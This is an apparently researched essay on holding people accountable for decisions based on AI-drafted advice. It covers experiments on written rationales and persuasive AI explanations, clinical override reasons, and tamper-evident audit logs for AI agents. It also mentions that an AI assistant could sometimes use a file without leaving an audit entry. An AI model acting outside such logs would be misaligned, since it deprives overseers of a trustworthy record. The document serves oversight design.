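Students who wrote reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. Their acceptance rate was 45 percentage points higher for sound suggestions than for flawed ones, compared with 16 points for the other group. Those who wrote reasons had to justify rejections as well as acceptances, so they couldn't save themselves work by rejecting everything. A decision record should produce this kind of selective reliance, and the effect is large for a requirement that takes so little effort.

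But students who wrote reasons still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions. Tao and colleagues read the justifications and found that many were superficial and that some students lacked the knowledge to spot the flaw. They note that their design shows that the requirement worked but not why. Having to write even a shallow reason may force someone to read a suggestion properly before accepting it.

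The effect on a minister would probably be smaller. The students were improving their own work, on a subject they were studying. Half of the suggestions were bad, so a student who looked for problems soon found one. A good drafting tool makes fewer mistakes. Wharton professors Bastani and Cachon argue that as an AI system becomes more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee it, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The experiment also took place in a single class, so it can't show whether people keep writing real reasons once the form becomes routine. That question needs evidence from clinics and courts.

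The most important difference may be how much is decided at once. Tao and colleagues point out that commercial writing assistants often list many suggestions and then ask whether to apply them all, which makes accepting everything the easiest choice. Similarly, when signing a briefing, the minister accepts the expiry date, the hospital forecast and the claim about the drug's effectiveness all at once, and can write a sincere rationale that addresses only one of them.

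The form could get closer to what the students did by listing the three or four claims the recommendation depends on and asking for a sentence on each. A minister who had to write why they believed the drug works against this winter's strain would have had a reason to open the laboratory bulletin. No experiment described here has tested this on senior officials, but one would be fairly easy to run.

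Some teachers already use something close to a full decision record. Tao and colleagues mention instructors in Australia who have students keep a "decision log", with 50 to 75 words justifying each decision to adopt or reject an AI output. They also describe a study by Alshehri and colleagues in which students logged their prompts, the outputs they consulted, their decisions and their reasons. The students' writing became more fluent, and they rated their own critical thinking more highly. But the log was only one part of a larger teaching programme, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement it caused.

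### Reasons that the AI writes

None of this applies to reasons written by the model. A well-argued briefing can make the minister less likely to question its recommendation.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 228 people screened 48 entries to an innovation competition. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of them were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some worked without AI, some saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw both the recommendation and a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The written rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality compared with the recommendation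 alone.

A newer version of the paper is less favourable to the rationales. According to Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the researchers now find that bare recommendations improved decisions and that recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners who read a rationale were particularly likely to go along with a mistaken rejection. The researchers think the text replaced the screeners' own checking. A rejection counted as mistaken if an expert panel disagreed with it, and nobody yet knows which of the projects would have succeeded.

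In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain income, then checked their answers against the facts. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters of them also saw an explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Explanations made people follow the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, so their accuracy hardly changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may also have made it harder for people to tell good predictions from bad ones.

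Expertise offers some protection against uncritical reliance on AI. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment on diagnosing skin conditions in which clinicians were much harder to persuade than lay people when an AI explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Most health ministers are lay people on subjects such as the pharmacology of an antiviral, so they may lack this protection.

Sources help readers more than explanations do. In an experiment with 308 people, Liao, Lombrozo, Russakovsky and their co-authors varied the two separately. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. *Is That Clear?* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that both can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

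A minister needs some explanation, because a bare recommendation to "release" gives no basis for a decision that the minister will have to defend in public. But the department can control how the briefing presents that explanation. It could put the sources for each main claim next to that claim, and include the best case against the recommendation. It should also keep the AI's argument out of the box where the minister writes the rationale. If that box already contains a fluent draft, the minister is exposed to the persuasive effect of a machine-written explanation without having to pause and write one.

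### Writing a view before seeing the advice

In all the cases so far, people wrote their reasons after seeing the advice. They could instead commit to a view first, so that they have something to compare the advice with.

The best-known test is Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's *To Trust or to Think* (2021), on which Tao and colleagues modelled their own experiment. Participants made decisions with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these obstacles reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked the more effective designs least. This is a practical problem because a minister who dislikes a step can tell the private office to skip it.

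Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. They seem to have become attached to their first answer, which can be as harmful as automation bias.

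It isn't clear from this evidence that writing down a view beforehand works better than writing reasons afterwards. The students in Tao and colleagues' experiment became more selective, while the radiologists became more sceptical of everything. But the tasks and the people were very different, and neither experiment compared the two methods directly.

A department could ask the minister for questions instead of a provisional decision, which the minister might become attached to. Questions also suit a minister who knows little about the subject before reading the briefing. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people got better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a model's answers. Suppose that at 18:35, five minutes before opening the briefing, the minister had written, "How long can the hospitals last? Does the drug still work against this strain?"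 The minister would have found an answer to only the first question in the briefing, and so would have had a specific reason to look through the folder before signing.

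## Do mandatory written reasons stay meaningful in daily use?

Mandatory written reasons can change what people do while the requirement lasts, but people often enter a stock phrase or leave the reason blank. Results are best in trials where doctors had to justify a few kinds of questionable order, and worst with hospital software that requires reasons many times a day.

### Justifying an antibiotic

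*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. For 18 months, software at some practices prompted clinicians to type a justification whenever they prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that antibiotics don't help, such as a cold, acute bronchitis or influenza. The justification then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, the record stated that no justification was given. Clinicians could avoid either entry by cancelling the prescription.

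The share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic fell from 23.2% to 5.2% at practices with the requirement. At control practices, where clinicians had only received education about the guidelines, it fell from 24.1% to 13.1%. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the requirement lowered the share by 7 percentage points, so most of the fall would probably have happened without it.

The effect faded after the prompts stopped. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, the rate in the justification group rose from 6.1% to 10.2% over the next 12 months, while the control group's fell from 14.2% to 11.8%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Another group, which had received monthly emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers, still did significantly better than the controls a year later. The researchers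 suggest that clinicians may quickly notice when a prompt disappears, whereas the comparisons may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

A later trial at Northwestern Medicine had a similar pattern. Doctors who ordered a prostate cancer screening test for an older man against guidelines saw a warning that, without a justification, "the unnecessary test will be noted on the health record". HealthDay's *Doctor 'Alert' Warnings Helped One Health System Reduce Unnecessary Tests* reports that these tests fell by 9% over 18 months and unnecessary urine tests in women fell by almost 6%. After the alerts ended, the effect on urine tests lasted but the effect on prostate tests did not, according to HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025). The alerts also warned about harm to patients, so the trial can't show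 how much of the effect came from asking for a reason.

Both trials measured what doctors ordered, not how well they reasoned. A doctor who cancels a prescription to avoid typing has made a better decision without thinking harder. That is fine when the guideline is nearly always right, but nobody knows whether an AI briefing on an antiviral stockpile is that reliable.

### Dismissing a drug alert

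Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact badly, and often asks for a reason if they prescribe both anyway. *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Grizzle et al., 2007) examined 291,890 such overrides at six US Veterans Affairs medical centres. A reason was mandatory for the most serious alerts, yet 53% of those entries were blank, possibly because the software accepted a space as a reason. Pharmacists on the research team rated only 20% of the entries as useful for checking the prescription, and less than half of those that contained text. A common entry, "patient has been taking combination", left out whether the patient had tolerated it.

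The results from two hospitals in Riyadh are worse. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) counted 4.2 million overrides in two and a half years. In 37.7% of them, the doctor chose the menu option for giving no reason. In another 43.3%, the doctor chose "physician approved override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Doctors typed their own text in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of that text was nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

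The doctors left almost no explanation for dismissing the alerts, but two clinical pharmacists who reviewed 307 of the overrides judged 79% of them appropriate. An investigator who treats a poor rationale as proof of a poor decision will therefore often be wrong.

A plausible reason can also be false. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed 496 overrides by US primary care providers and judged about a third of them inappropriate. The most common reason, chosen 43.9% of the time, was "will monitor as recommended". The researchers checked the charts for 121 appropriate overrides with that reason and found that the provider had done the monitoring in only 43.

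The number of requests is probably a large part of the problem. Inpatient doctors in Riyadh received 323 alerts for every 100 drugs they ordered, too many to write a thoughtful explanation for each. The antibiotic trial asked for a reason only for a narrow group of prescriptions. A minister who signs two major decisions a week would get few requests, as in the trial, but an official who uses the drafting tool forty times a day could get too many to answer thoughtfully, as in Riyadh.

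How a system collects reasons matters too. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) found 177 different menu reasons across ten US sites, and many sites offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions. *Coded entry versus free-text and alert overrides* (Seidling, Paterno and colleagues, 2010) compared two prescribing systems that used the same database of interactions. Doctors chose reasons from a menu in one and typed them in the other, and the reasons matched in only 46% of cases. Doctors who typed often explained why they thought the alert was wrong, which the menu didn't let them do. But typed reasons were hard to count because doctors wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 different ways.

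Typed reasons can help the people who maintain the tool. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied a blood pressure alert. Some doctors commented that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, and others that another doctor was responsible for the problem. A department could use typed reasons in the same way, but only if someone who can change the tool reads them.

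### Departing from a risk score

Since June 2011, Kentucky law has recommended release without money bail for defendants to whom an algorithm gives a low or moderate risk score, and judges who set money bail anyway have had to give a reason. The Marshall Project's *Kentucky’s Protracted Struggle to Get Rid of Bail* (2015) found that some judges wrote or said only "flight risk" or "danger". Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) explains that giving a reason took little effort, because judges typically decided in a few minutes by phone and needed to say only a few words to the court officer on the line.

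The Marshall Project describes a truck driver, David Jones, whose score indicated he was unlikely to skip court or be arrested again. His lawyer asked four times for bail he could afford, and each time a judge refused because the charge was serious. He spent 14 months in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. The judges' reason was true, but it applied to everyone facing that charge, so it didn't explain why the score was wrong about him.

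According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found that judges changed how they set bail at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

The recommendations did have some effect. Albright found that decisions not to require money rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, and estimated that the recommendation itself raised them by 30–40% in borderline cases. This is compatible with the small rise in releases, since many defendants who had to post money did so and were released anyway.

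Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, only a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it. The law introduced the recommendation and the duty to explain at the same time, so the study can't fully separate their effects. But a judge can meet that duty by saying "flight risk", which takes two seconds, so protection from blame is the more plausible cause.

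Stock reasons can also hide a pattern that is visible only when someone compares many cases. A study reported by The Intercept (2020) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and require money bail when the defendant was Black. A reason such as "flight risk" would look the same in each file, whatever the defendant's race.

*Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) proposes that judges write reasons for every bail decision except unconditional release, and suggests several safeguards against boilerplate. Judges would have to refer to the facts of the case, and auditors would look for repeated wording. Under the strictest proposal, a reviewing court would consider only the first judge's written reasons and release the defendant if they were inadequate. Judges would then have a strong motive to write specific reasons, because vague ones could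 get their decision overturned. Smith is less hopeful about checklists, such as the one Oklahoma's criminal appeals court approved in October 2025, because ticking a box takes less thought than writing an explanation.

A more encouraging example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score when they decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. The workers had other information about the families to compare the score with. Clerks in Polish job centres, by contrast, changed an algorithm's classification of unemployed people in fewer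 than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. The foundation lists lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors among the reasons.

### When only disagreement needs a reason

Most of these rules require a reason only when someone departs from the machine's recommendation or the guideline, so following it takes less effort.

Suppose the minister thinks the briefing's recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, and loses *L* from a wrong decision, whether by following bad advice or rejecting good advice. If no written reason is required, the minister should depart from the advice once *p* passes 50%. If departing requires a written reason, which adds a burden of *c* in time and trouble, the expected loss is *pL* from following the advice and (1 − *p*)*L* + *c* from departing from it. The minister will then depart only if *p* is greater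 than ½ + *c*/(2*L*). If *c* is a fifth of *L*, the minister has to be more than 60% sure that the advice is wrong.

The threshold rises further if people partly blame the tool for bad advice. If this halves the minister's loss from following bad advice, the minister would have to be 67% sure that the briefing was wrong before rejecting it without paperwork, and 80% sure with it. With the paperwork, a minister who was 75% sure that the briefing was wrong would still sign it.

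This bias is useful when the default is good. Meeker and colleagues wanted fewer antibiotics for colds, and Kentucky's legislators wanted fewer people in jail for lack of money. A department that adopts the same rule for AI briefings assumes that the briefings deserve the same deference.

The obvious remedy is to require a reason whether the minister agrees or disagrees. The effort *c* then applies to both choices and cancels out, which returns the thresholds to 50% and 67%. This does not address blame, and it may not fully equalise the effort, because the minister can copy a reason for agreeing straight from the briefing, while a reason for disagreeing must be found elsewhere. The form could reduce this difference by requiring anyone who agrees to answer the strongest point against the recommendation.

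Students in Tao and colleagues' experiment became more selective under a two-sided rule. But no group had to explain only rejections, so the experiment doesn't show that a one-sided rule would have worked less well. Adding such a group would be an easy and useful test.

Under a two-sided rule, officials who accept 19 out of 20 suggestions would have to write 20 times as many reasons as under a rule that covers only rejections. That much extra writing could easily bring back entries like "Gjgfh". For decisions as important as the stockpile, a reason every time seems worth the effort. For routine use, a department could announce that it will ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, whether or not the official agreed with the tool.

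### Does a signature excuse a bad tool?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage people to supervise government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools, because officials can answer criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame then falls on that human rather than on the agency that chose the tool or the company that sold it.

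A decision record could have this effect. The minister's name is on the stockpile rationale, but the record may not name the person who set the search to stop at twelve documents. Spatola (2026) makes a similar complaint about human review that becomes "procedural theater" in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, and wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot a tool's failures after long exposure to it.

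Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, before it adopts a tool. The public could then review and reject the agency's proposal.

One could object that Green is too pessimistic about people, since the Allegheny workers did catch errors. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024), overseers are likely to do this when they have the power to intervene, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. A minister with twelve minutes and a two-page briefing can intervene but lacks much of the relevant information. The objection is compatible with Green's proposal, because an agency with evidence like Allegheny's could use it to pass his test.

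Catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as providing a justification, protecting the dignity of those affected and slowing a process down. This is a fair point, but it supports a more modest claim for decision records than that they help catch the AI's errors. A minister who can explain a decision to the public is valuable even if they miss most of the AI's mistakes, as long as nobody presents their signature as a safety check on the AI.

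The log partly addresses the problem of blame if it records who approved and set up the tool. The rationale won't include this, so a department that keeps rationales but drops the log as too expensive would create the problem Green warns about.

### Rationales that an AI wrote

Every finding so far rests on the assumption that a person wrote the reason. A minister or an aide can now paste the briefing into a chatbot and ask for a sixty-word reason in the first person. The result will mention the facts of the case and avoid repeated wording, so it will pass most of Smith's tests for boilerplate. Officials have already had a chatbot write their reasons, as when ChatGPT wrote the "DEI rationales" for cancelled US humanities grants.

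There is little direct evidence on how often officials use AI to write their reasons. Academic peer review is a reasonable comparison, because it also requires busy professionals to give reasons for a judgement. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and officials face deadlines too. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for another large AI conference were written entirely by AI. The rate among officials may be lower, because AI researchers are unusually keen users of these tools.

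AI-written reasons this short can't be reliably detected from the text alone. When OpenAI released a detector in 2023, it warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, and withdrew it within months for low accuracy. The minister's stockpile rationale has about 340 characters. Detectors can also lead to false accusations. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors are much better on long passages, but an official can still rewrite a few sentences by hand to avoid detection.

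The department's log can show whether someone used its own drafting tool to write the rationale, but not whether they used a chatbot on a personal phone. A better clue is whether the rationale contains information that wasn't in the pipeline. The minister's rationale mentions a call from two hospital directors that morning, and an investigator can ask them whether they made it. A chatbot could invent such a call, but the minister would then have signed a false statement that the directors could contradict.

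### Asking instead of filing

A department could ask the minister to spend two minutes explaining the decision aloud to a private secretary, who records the explanation. This makes it harder to have a chatbot supply the reasons, although an aide can still prepare a script. Speech alone doesn't prevent stock answers, since Kentucky's judges said "flight risk" over the phone as readily as they wrote it.

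Follow-up questions would help more. A reviewer who has the log can ask about something the briefing left out, such as "What would you do if the strain were resistant?" A minister who had thought about the drug could answer in a sentence, and one who had only read the recommendation would probably struggle. The questions have to come before the release goes ahead, from a reviewer whose career doesn't depend on the minister. Questioning takes a skilled person's time, so a department could do it only for major decisions and a sample of the rest. Nobody appears to have tested such questioning against written rationales in a government office.

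The easiest option is to require a statement of what evidence would change the decision, as the US intelligence standards do. An AI can draft this statement too, but the minister is still committed to it. Suppose the stockpile rationale says that two weeks of falling hospital admissions would change the decision. If admissions then fall for two weeks in February and the lorries keep leaving the warehouse, a reviewer can point to the rationale and ask the minister why.

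## How can a log show that it has been altered?

A log can show that it has been altered if each entry contains a hash of the previous entry and someone outside the organisation holds a copy of the latest hash. Without these safeguards, the reviewer who asks the minister in February about falling admissions has only a rationale stored on the department's server, which someone could have rewritten since January.

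### Chaining the entries

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte fingerprint for a file of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint.

The log's software builds a chain by including the previous entry's hash in each new entry before hashing that entry. Suppose the department logs three steps of the stockpile decision. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

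| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:21: model D drafts the briefing | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:45: Official B cuts the forecast passage from 90 words to 15 | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 18:50: the minister's rationale | b94a | 2f60 |

In March, somebody who wants to hide the size of the cut changes "15" to "75" in entry 2. The entry's hash becomes e3d8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b94a, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will find a broken link. The forger can write e3d8 into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3 from 2f60 to 51c7. In a longer log, the forger would have to recalculate every later hash too, which a computer does quickly. The forged chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash from the original.

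The last hash therefore needs protection. The software signs it with a private key that only the log's operator holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The department then deposits the signed hash with an outside body, such as the national archive. If the archive received 2f60 in January and an auditor calculates 51c7 from the same three entries in March, someone has changed the log. The two hashes don't show which entry changed, so the auditor would need an old copy of the log to find out.

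Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested these layers of protection on a log for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long series of actions. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. A hash chain alone exposed every change except the one to the final entry, because no later entry contained that entry's hash. In the stockpile log, the final entry is the minister's rationale, probably the one somebody would most want to change. Sealing the entries in batches exposed all ten changes. But neither method could detect a complete alternative log with its own consistent hashes until the researchers compared it with hashes published elsewhere.

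### Proving that one entry belongs to a large log

To check one entry in a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry up to the latest hash. If the department's log had a million entries, a court checking the record of one decision might need hundreds of thousands of unrelated entries.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, is left.

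With eight entries, there are four pairs, then two groups of four, then the root. To prove that entry 8 is in the log, the department supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes of entry 7, the pair 5–6 and the group 1–4. The auditor hashes entry 8, combines the result with each of these three hashes in turn and compares the final hash with the deposited root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The court can check the stockpile entry without reading anyone else's entries.

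A consistency proof shows that entries have been added to a log without changing the earlier ones. Suppose the archive received the root of the first four entries in January, and the log has eight entries by February. The new root is the hash of two values, the old root and the hash of the group 5–8. The department supplies the hash of that group, and the archive combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, nobody has changed the first four entries. If somebody had edited entry 2, the result would not match. The same method works for other log sizes but requires a few more hashes.

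### If someone steals the key

An intruder who takes over the server can also take the secret key that the software uses to authenticate log entries. If the log has what Bellare and Yee named forward integrity, the stolen key doesn't help the intruder forge entries from before the theft.

In the 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey designed a log that can reveal whether an intruder has changed earlier entries. The software starts with a secret key K₀ and stores a copy on a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses K₀ to calculate an authentication code for the first entry. Then it hashes K₀ to get K₁, deletes K₀ and uses K₁ for the next entry, and so on, with Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ). Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an intruder who finds K₅₀ can calculate K₅₁ but not K₄₉. The trusted computer can calculate every key from K₀ and check all the codes.

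If an intruder had broken into the department's server at 17:00 on 14 January, they could have forged the rationale logged at 18:50 but not the record of Official B's cut at 15:45.

However, anyone who holds K₀ can recalculate all the keys. If the department keeps K₀ itself, forward integrity protects the log from intruders but not from the department.

### Why the log needs an outside witness

The department is the more important suspect, because it has the strongest reason to make the record look better after a bad decision. Anyone who holds the whole log and its keys can rewrite the log from the first entry, sign it again and pass every internal check. They can also keep two versions and show one to the court and the other to the auditor. The court and the auditor would discover the second version only by comparing their latest hashes with each other or with those held by a witness.

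The witness has to be independent. In *AIREP*, a proposed format for records of AI decisions, Abak (2026) points out that a different signing key isn't enough, since one organisation can hold several keys. The person checking the log must also have reason to accept the witness as separate. A witness can be dishonest and sign conflicting versions, so the department should use more than one witness for important decisions.

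Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer to publish the hashes on a public blockchain, because the parties to a dispute then don't need to have agreed on a witness in advance. They estimate that publishing after every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a secondary network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. But they concede that a timestamping authority or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already agreed on an auditor. A government can name its audit office as the witness by law, so it has little need for a blockchain.

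The timing of deposits matters more. At one entry per second, a deposit every 1,000 entries leaves about 17 minutes of records that an intruder could alter unnoticed. A department could make a deposit each time a minister signs.

### Transparency services

A transparency service is an outside organisation that logs other people's signed statements and issues receipts for them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out a standard for such services, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). The Internet Engineering Task Force published it as RFC 9943. The standard was written for software suppliers, who might register a security test or a list of components, but the format accepts any kind of statement. SCITT generalises Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates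 that identify websites.

For the stockpile decision, the department would sign a statement containing the hash of the finished record and send that statement to such a service at 18:52. The service would check the signature, check the statement against its published admission rules, add it to its log and return a receipt. The receipt is a signed inclusion proof, so a court could check it two years later without contacting the service. The department could register the same statement with several services without giving any of them the record itself.

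The receipt also helps guard against rationales written after the event, because it proves that the rationale existed when the service logged it. If that was before the first lorry left the warehouse, the minister can't have invented the reasons after learning how the release went. And if the rationale's entry contains the hash of the edited briefing, the entry can't be older than that briefing.

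The minister can still correct a mistake by registering a new statement on the same subject, but the old one stays in the log. SCITT requires services to support inclusion proofs but makes consistency proofs optional. A department should require both, because an inclusion proof alone doesn't show that the service has left older entries unchanged.

### Four designs for AI systems

Four designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI. The most useful distinction between them is who signs the record, because that determines whom a reader has to trust.

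In Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder, the operator's own software writes the log. For each action, it records what the model proposed, which automatic rules applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. It also records the sources, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because some suppliers' contracts may prohibit logging it. A department that wants to keep the model's reasoning for the leads the model offers would have to add that reasoning to the log.

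Abak's AIREP also relies on the operator's signature, but it separates four events that many audit logs combine. In the stockpile case, these would be the minister's decision, the order to the warehouse, the loading of the lorries and the drug's arrival at hospitals. Evidence that one happened doesn't prove that the next did. AIREP grades each record. The lowest grade means only that the hashes are consistent, which is also true of a well-made fake. The middle grade requires a signature from a key the reader has accepted, and the highest requires an independent witness.

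*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving an AI agent's request sign the receipt instead. If another agency runs the stock database that the drafting tool queried at 14:21, that agency's receipt would show that the query took place and include a hash of the answer. The department couldn't forge or rewrite the receipt. The receipts are kept in a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read their contents. The scheme depends on services volunteering, and Figuera reports that none has adopted it.

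Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, addresses the risk that software releases an answer and then crashes before saving the log entry to disk, losing the evidence. Beshane's program checks each request against a fixed rule and returns a signed receipt with a field showing whether the entry had reached the disk.

| Design | Who signs | What it records | What the developers measured |
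|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | The operator | Each action by an agent, including approvals and sources | 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| AIREP (Abak) | The operator, plus a witness for the top grade | Decision, instruction, execution and effect | All 54 release checks passed; no speed test |
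| Notarized Agents (Figuera) | The service that receives the request | Type of action, result, time, and hashes of input and output | 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 to check it; 467 bytes |
| Durable receipts (Beshane) | The operator | The rule applied, its result and a hash of the request | 0.14 milliseconds without waiting for the disk, 16 with waiting |

Waiting for the disk causes by far the largest slowdown. It cut Beshane's program from about 27,000 requests per second to about 240. That could be a serious problem for a bank's chatbot, but not for a ministry. If the stockpile decision produced 100 log entries, waiting for the disk each time would add less than two seconds to a process that took over four hours.

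These figures come from developers testing their own prototypes on single computers, mostly with artificial workloads. Figuera's timings also exclude the network delay of sending a receipt to a public log. Beshane rebuilt the program after the released prototype failed to reproduce performance figures in an earlier paper. AIREP has had some outside testing, in which an independently written checker agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. The project attributes the disagreement to an error in the expected result it had supplied.

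None of the four designs is built mainly to record a person's reasons. The Agent Flight Recorder stores who approved an action, when they approved it and what they saw, but it has no field for why they approved it. A department would have to attach the reasons as a document and log the document's hash.

### What the log can't show

A false entry still gets a valid hash. If the minister invents the telephone call from two hospital directors, the log will prove that the minister gave that reason at 18:50 and that nobody has changed it since. Birkholz and colleagues state that registering a statement proves only who issued it, and Abak warns that someone with a valid key can sign a false report.

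The log also can't show that it captured every use of AI. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't a goal of their recorder. If an action bypasses the software that feeds the log, no entry exists and no link breaks. In 2025 a researcher reported that Microsoft's Copilot assistant could sometimes use a file without leaving the expected entry in its audit log, a gap that hashing the log would not have revealed.

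Even when a log is complete, its operator can leave entries out of a search result. If an investigator asks for every entry on the stockpile and the operator returns ten out of twenty, each of the ten will come with a valid inclusion proof, so the proofs won't show that any are missing. Figuera suggests three remedies. The operator can sign a statement that the list is exhaustive, which at least makes a false answer provable. The investigator can download the whole log and search it. Or the department can send its entries to several logs, so that all of their operators would have to hide the same ones.

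To find uses that never reached the log, an investigator needs records kept by someone else, starting with the supplier's invoice. If the supplier billed the department for 412 requests in January and the log contains 409, the investigator should look for the other three. Numbering the entries also helps, because a missing number reveals a deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest hardware attestation, which could prove that the logging software was running unmodified. None of these methods would detect someone using a chatbot on a personal phone.

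Rejecting unregistered statements can reduce the incentive to leave things out of the log. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A court or auditor could likewise give little weight to a rationale that the department registered only after somebody asked for it.

### Deleting content without breaking the log

A department must sometimes delete personal data, or destroy files once their retention period ends. It can do this without editing the log if the log contains only hashes and the prompts, documents and drafts are kept in ordinary storage. When the department deletes a draft, the draft's hash remains in the log and the chain stays intact. The department should also log the deletion, with the date and the rule that required it, so that an investigator can tell a lawful deletion from a missing file.

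A hash can still reveal short or predictable content. Suppose the department deletes a note containing only the name of a hospital director. Anyone who has the hash and a list of directors can hash every name on the list and find the match in under a second. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number, called a salt, to the content before hashing it, then delete the salt along with the content. AIREP's standard hash fields don't allow for this. Abak accepts that salted hashes may be appropriate in some cases, but warns against substituting them without saying so, because a reader would misinterpret the field.

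Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the content of each entry with its own key. The department can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand, and can erase an entry by destroying its key. It must also destroy the material the software used to derive that key, or the software could derive it again. The researchers don't claim that this method of erasure satisfies European data protection law. Whether it does may depend on what the remaining information reveals about a person.

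### How long signatures remain good evidence

A signature on a log is reliable only if the mathematics behind it is sound. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies name no algorithms in the statement and withhold the methods. According to them, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

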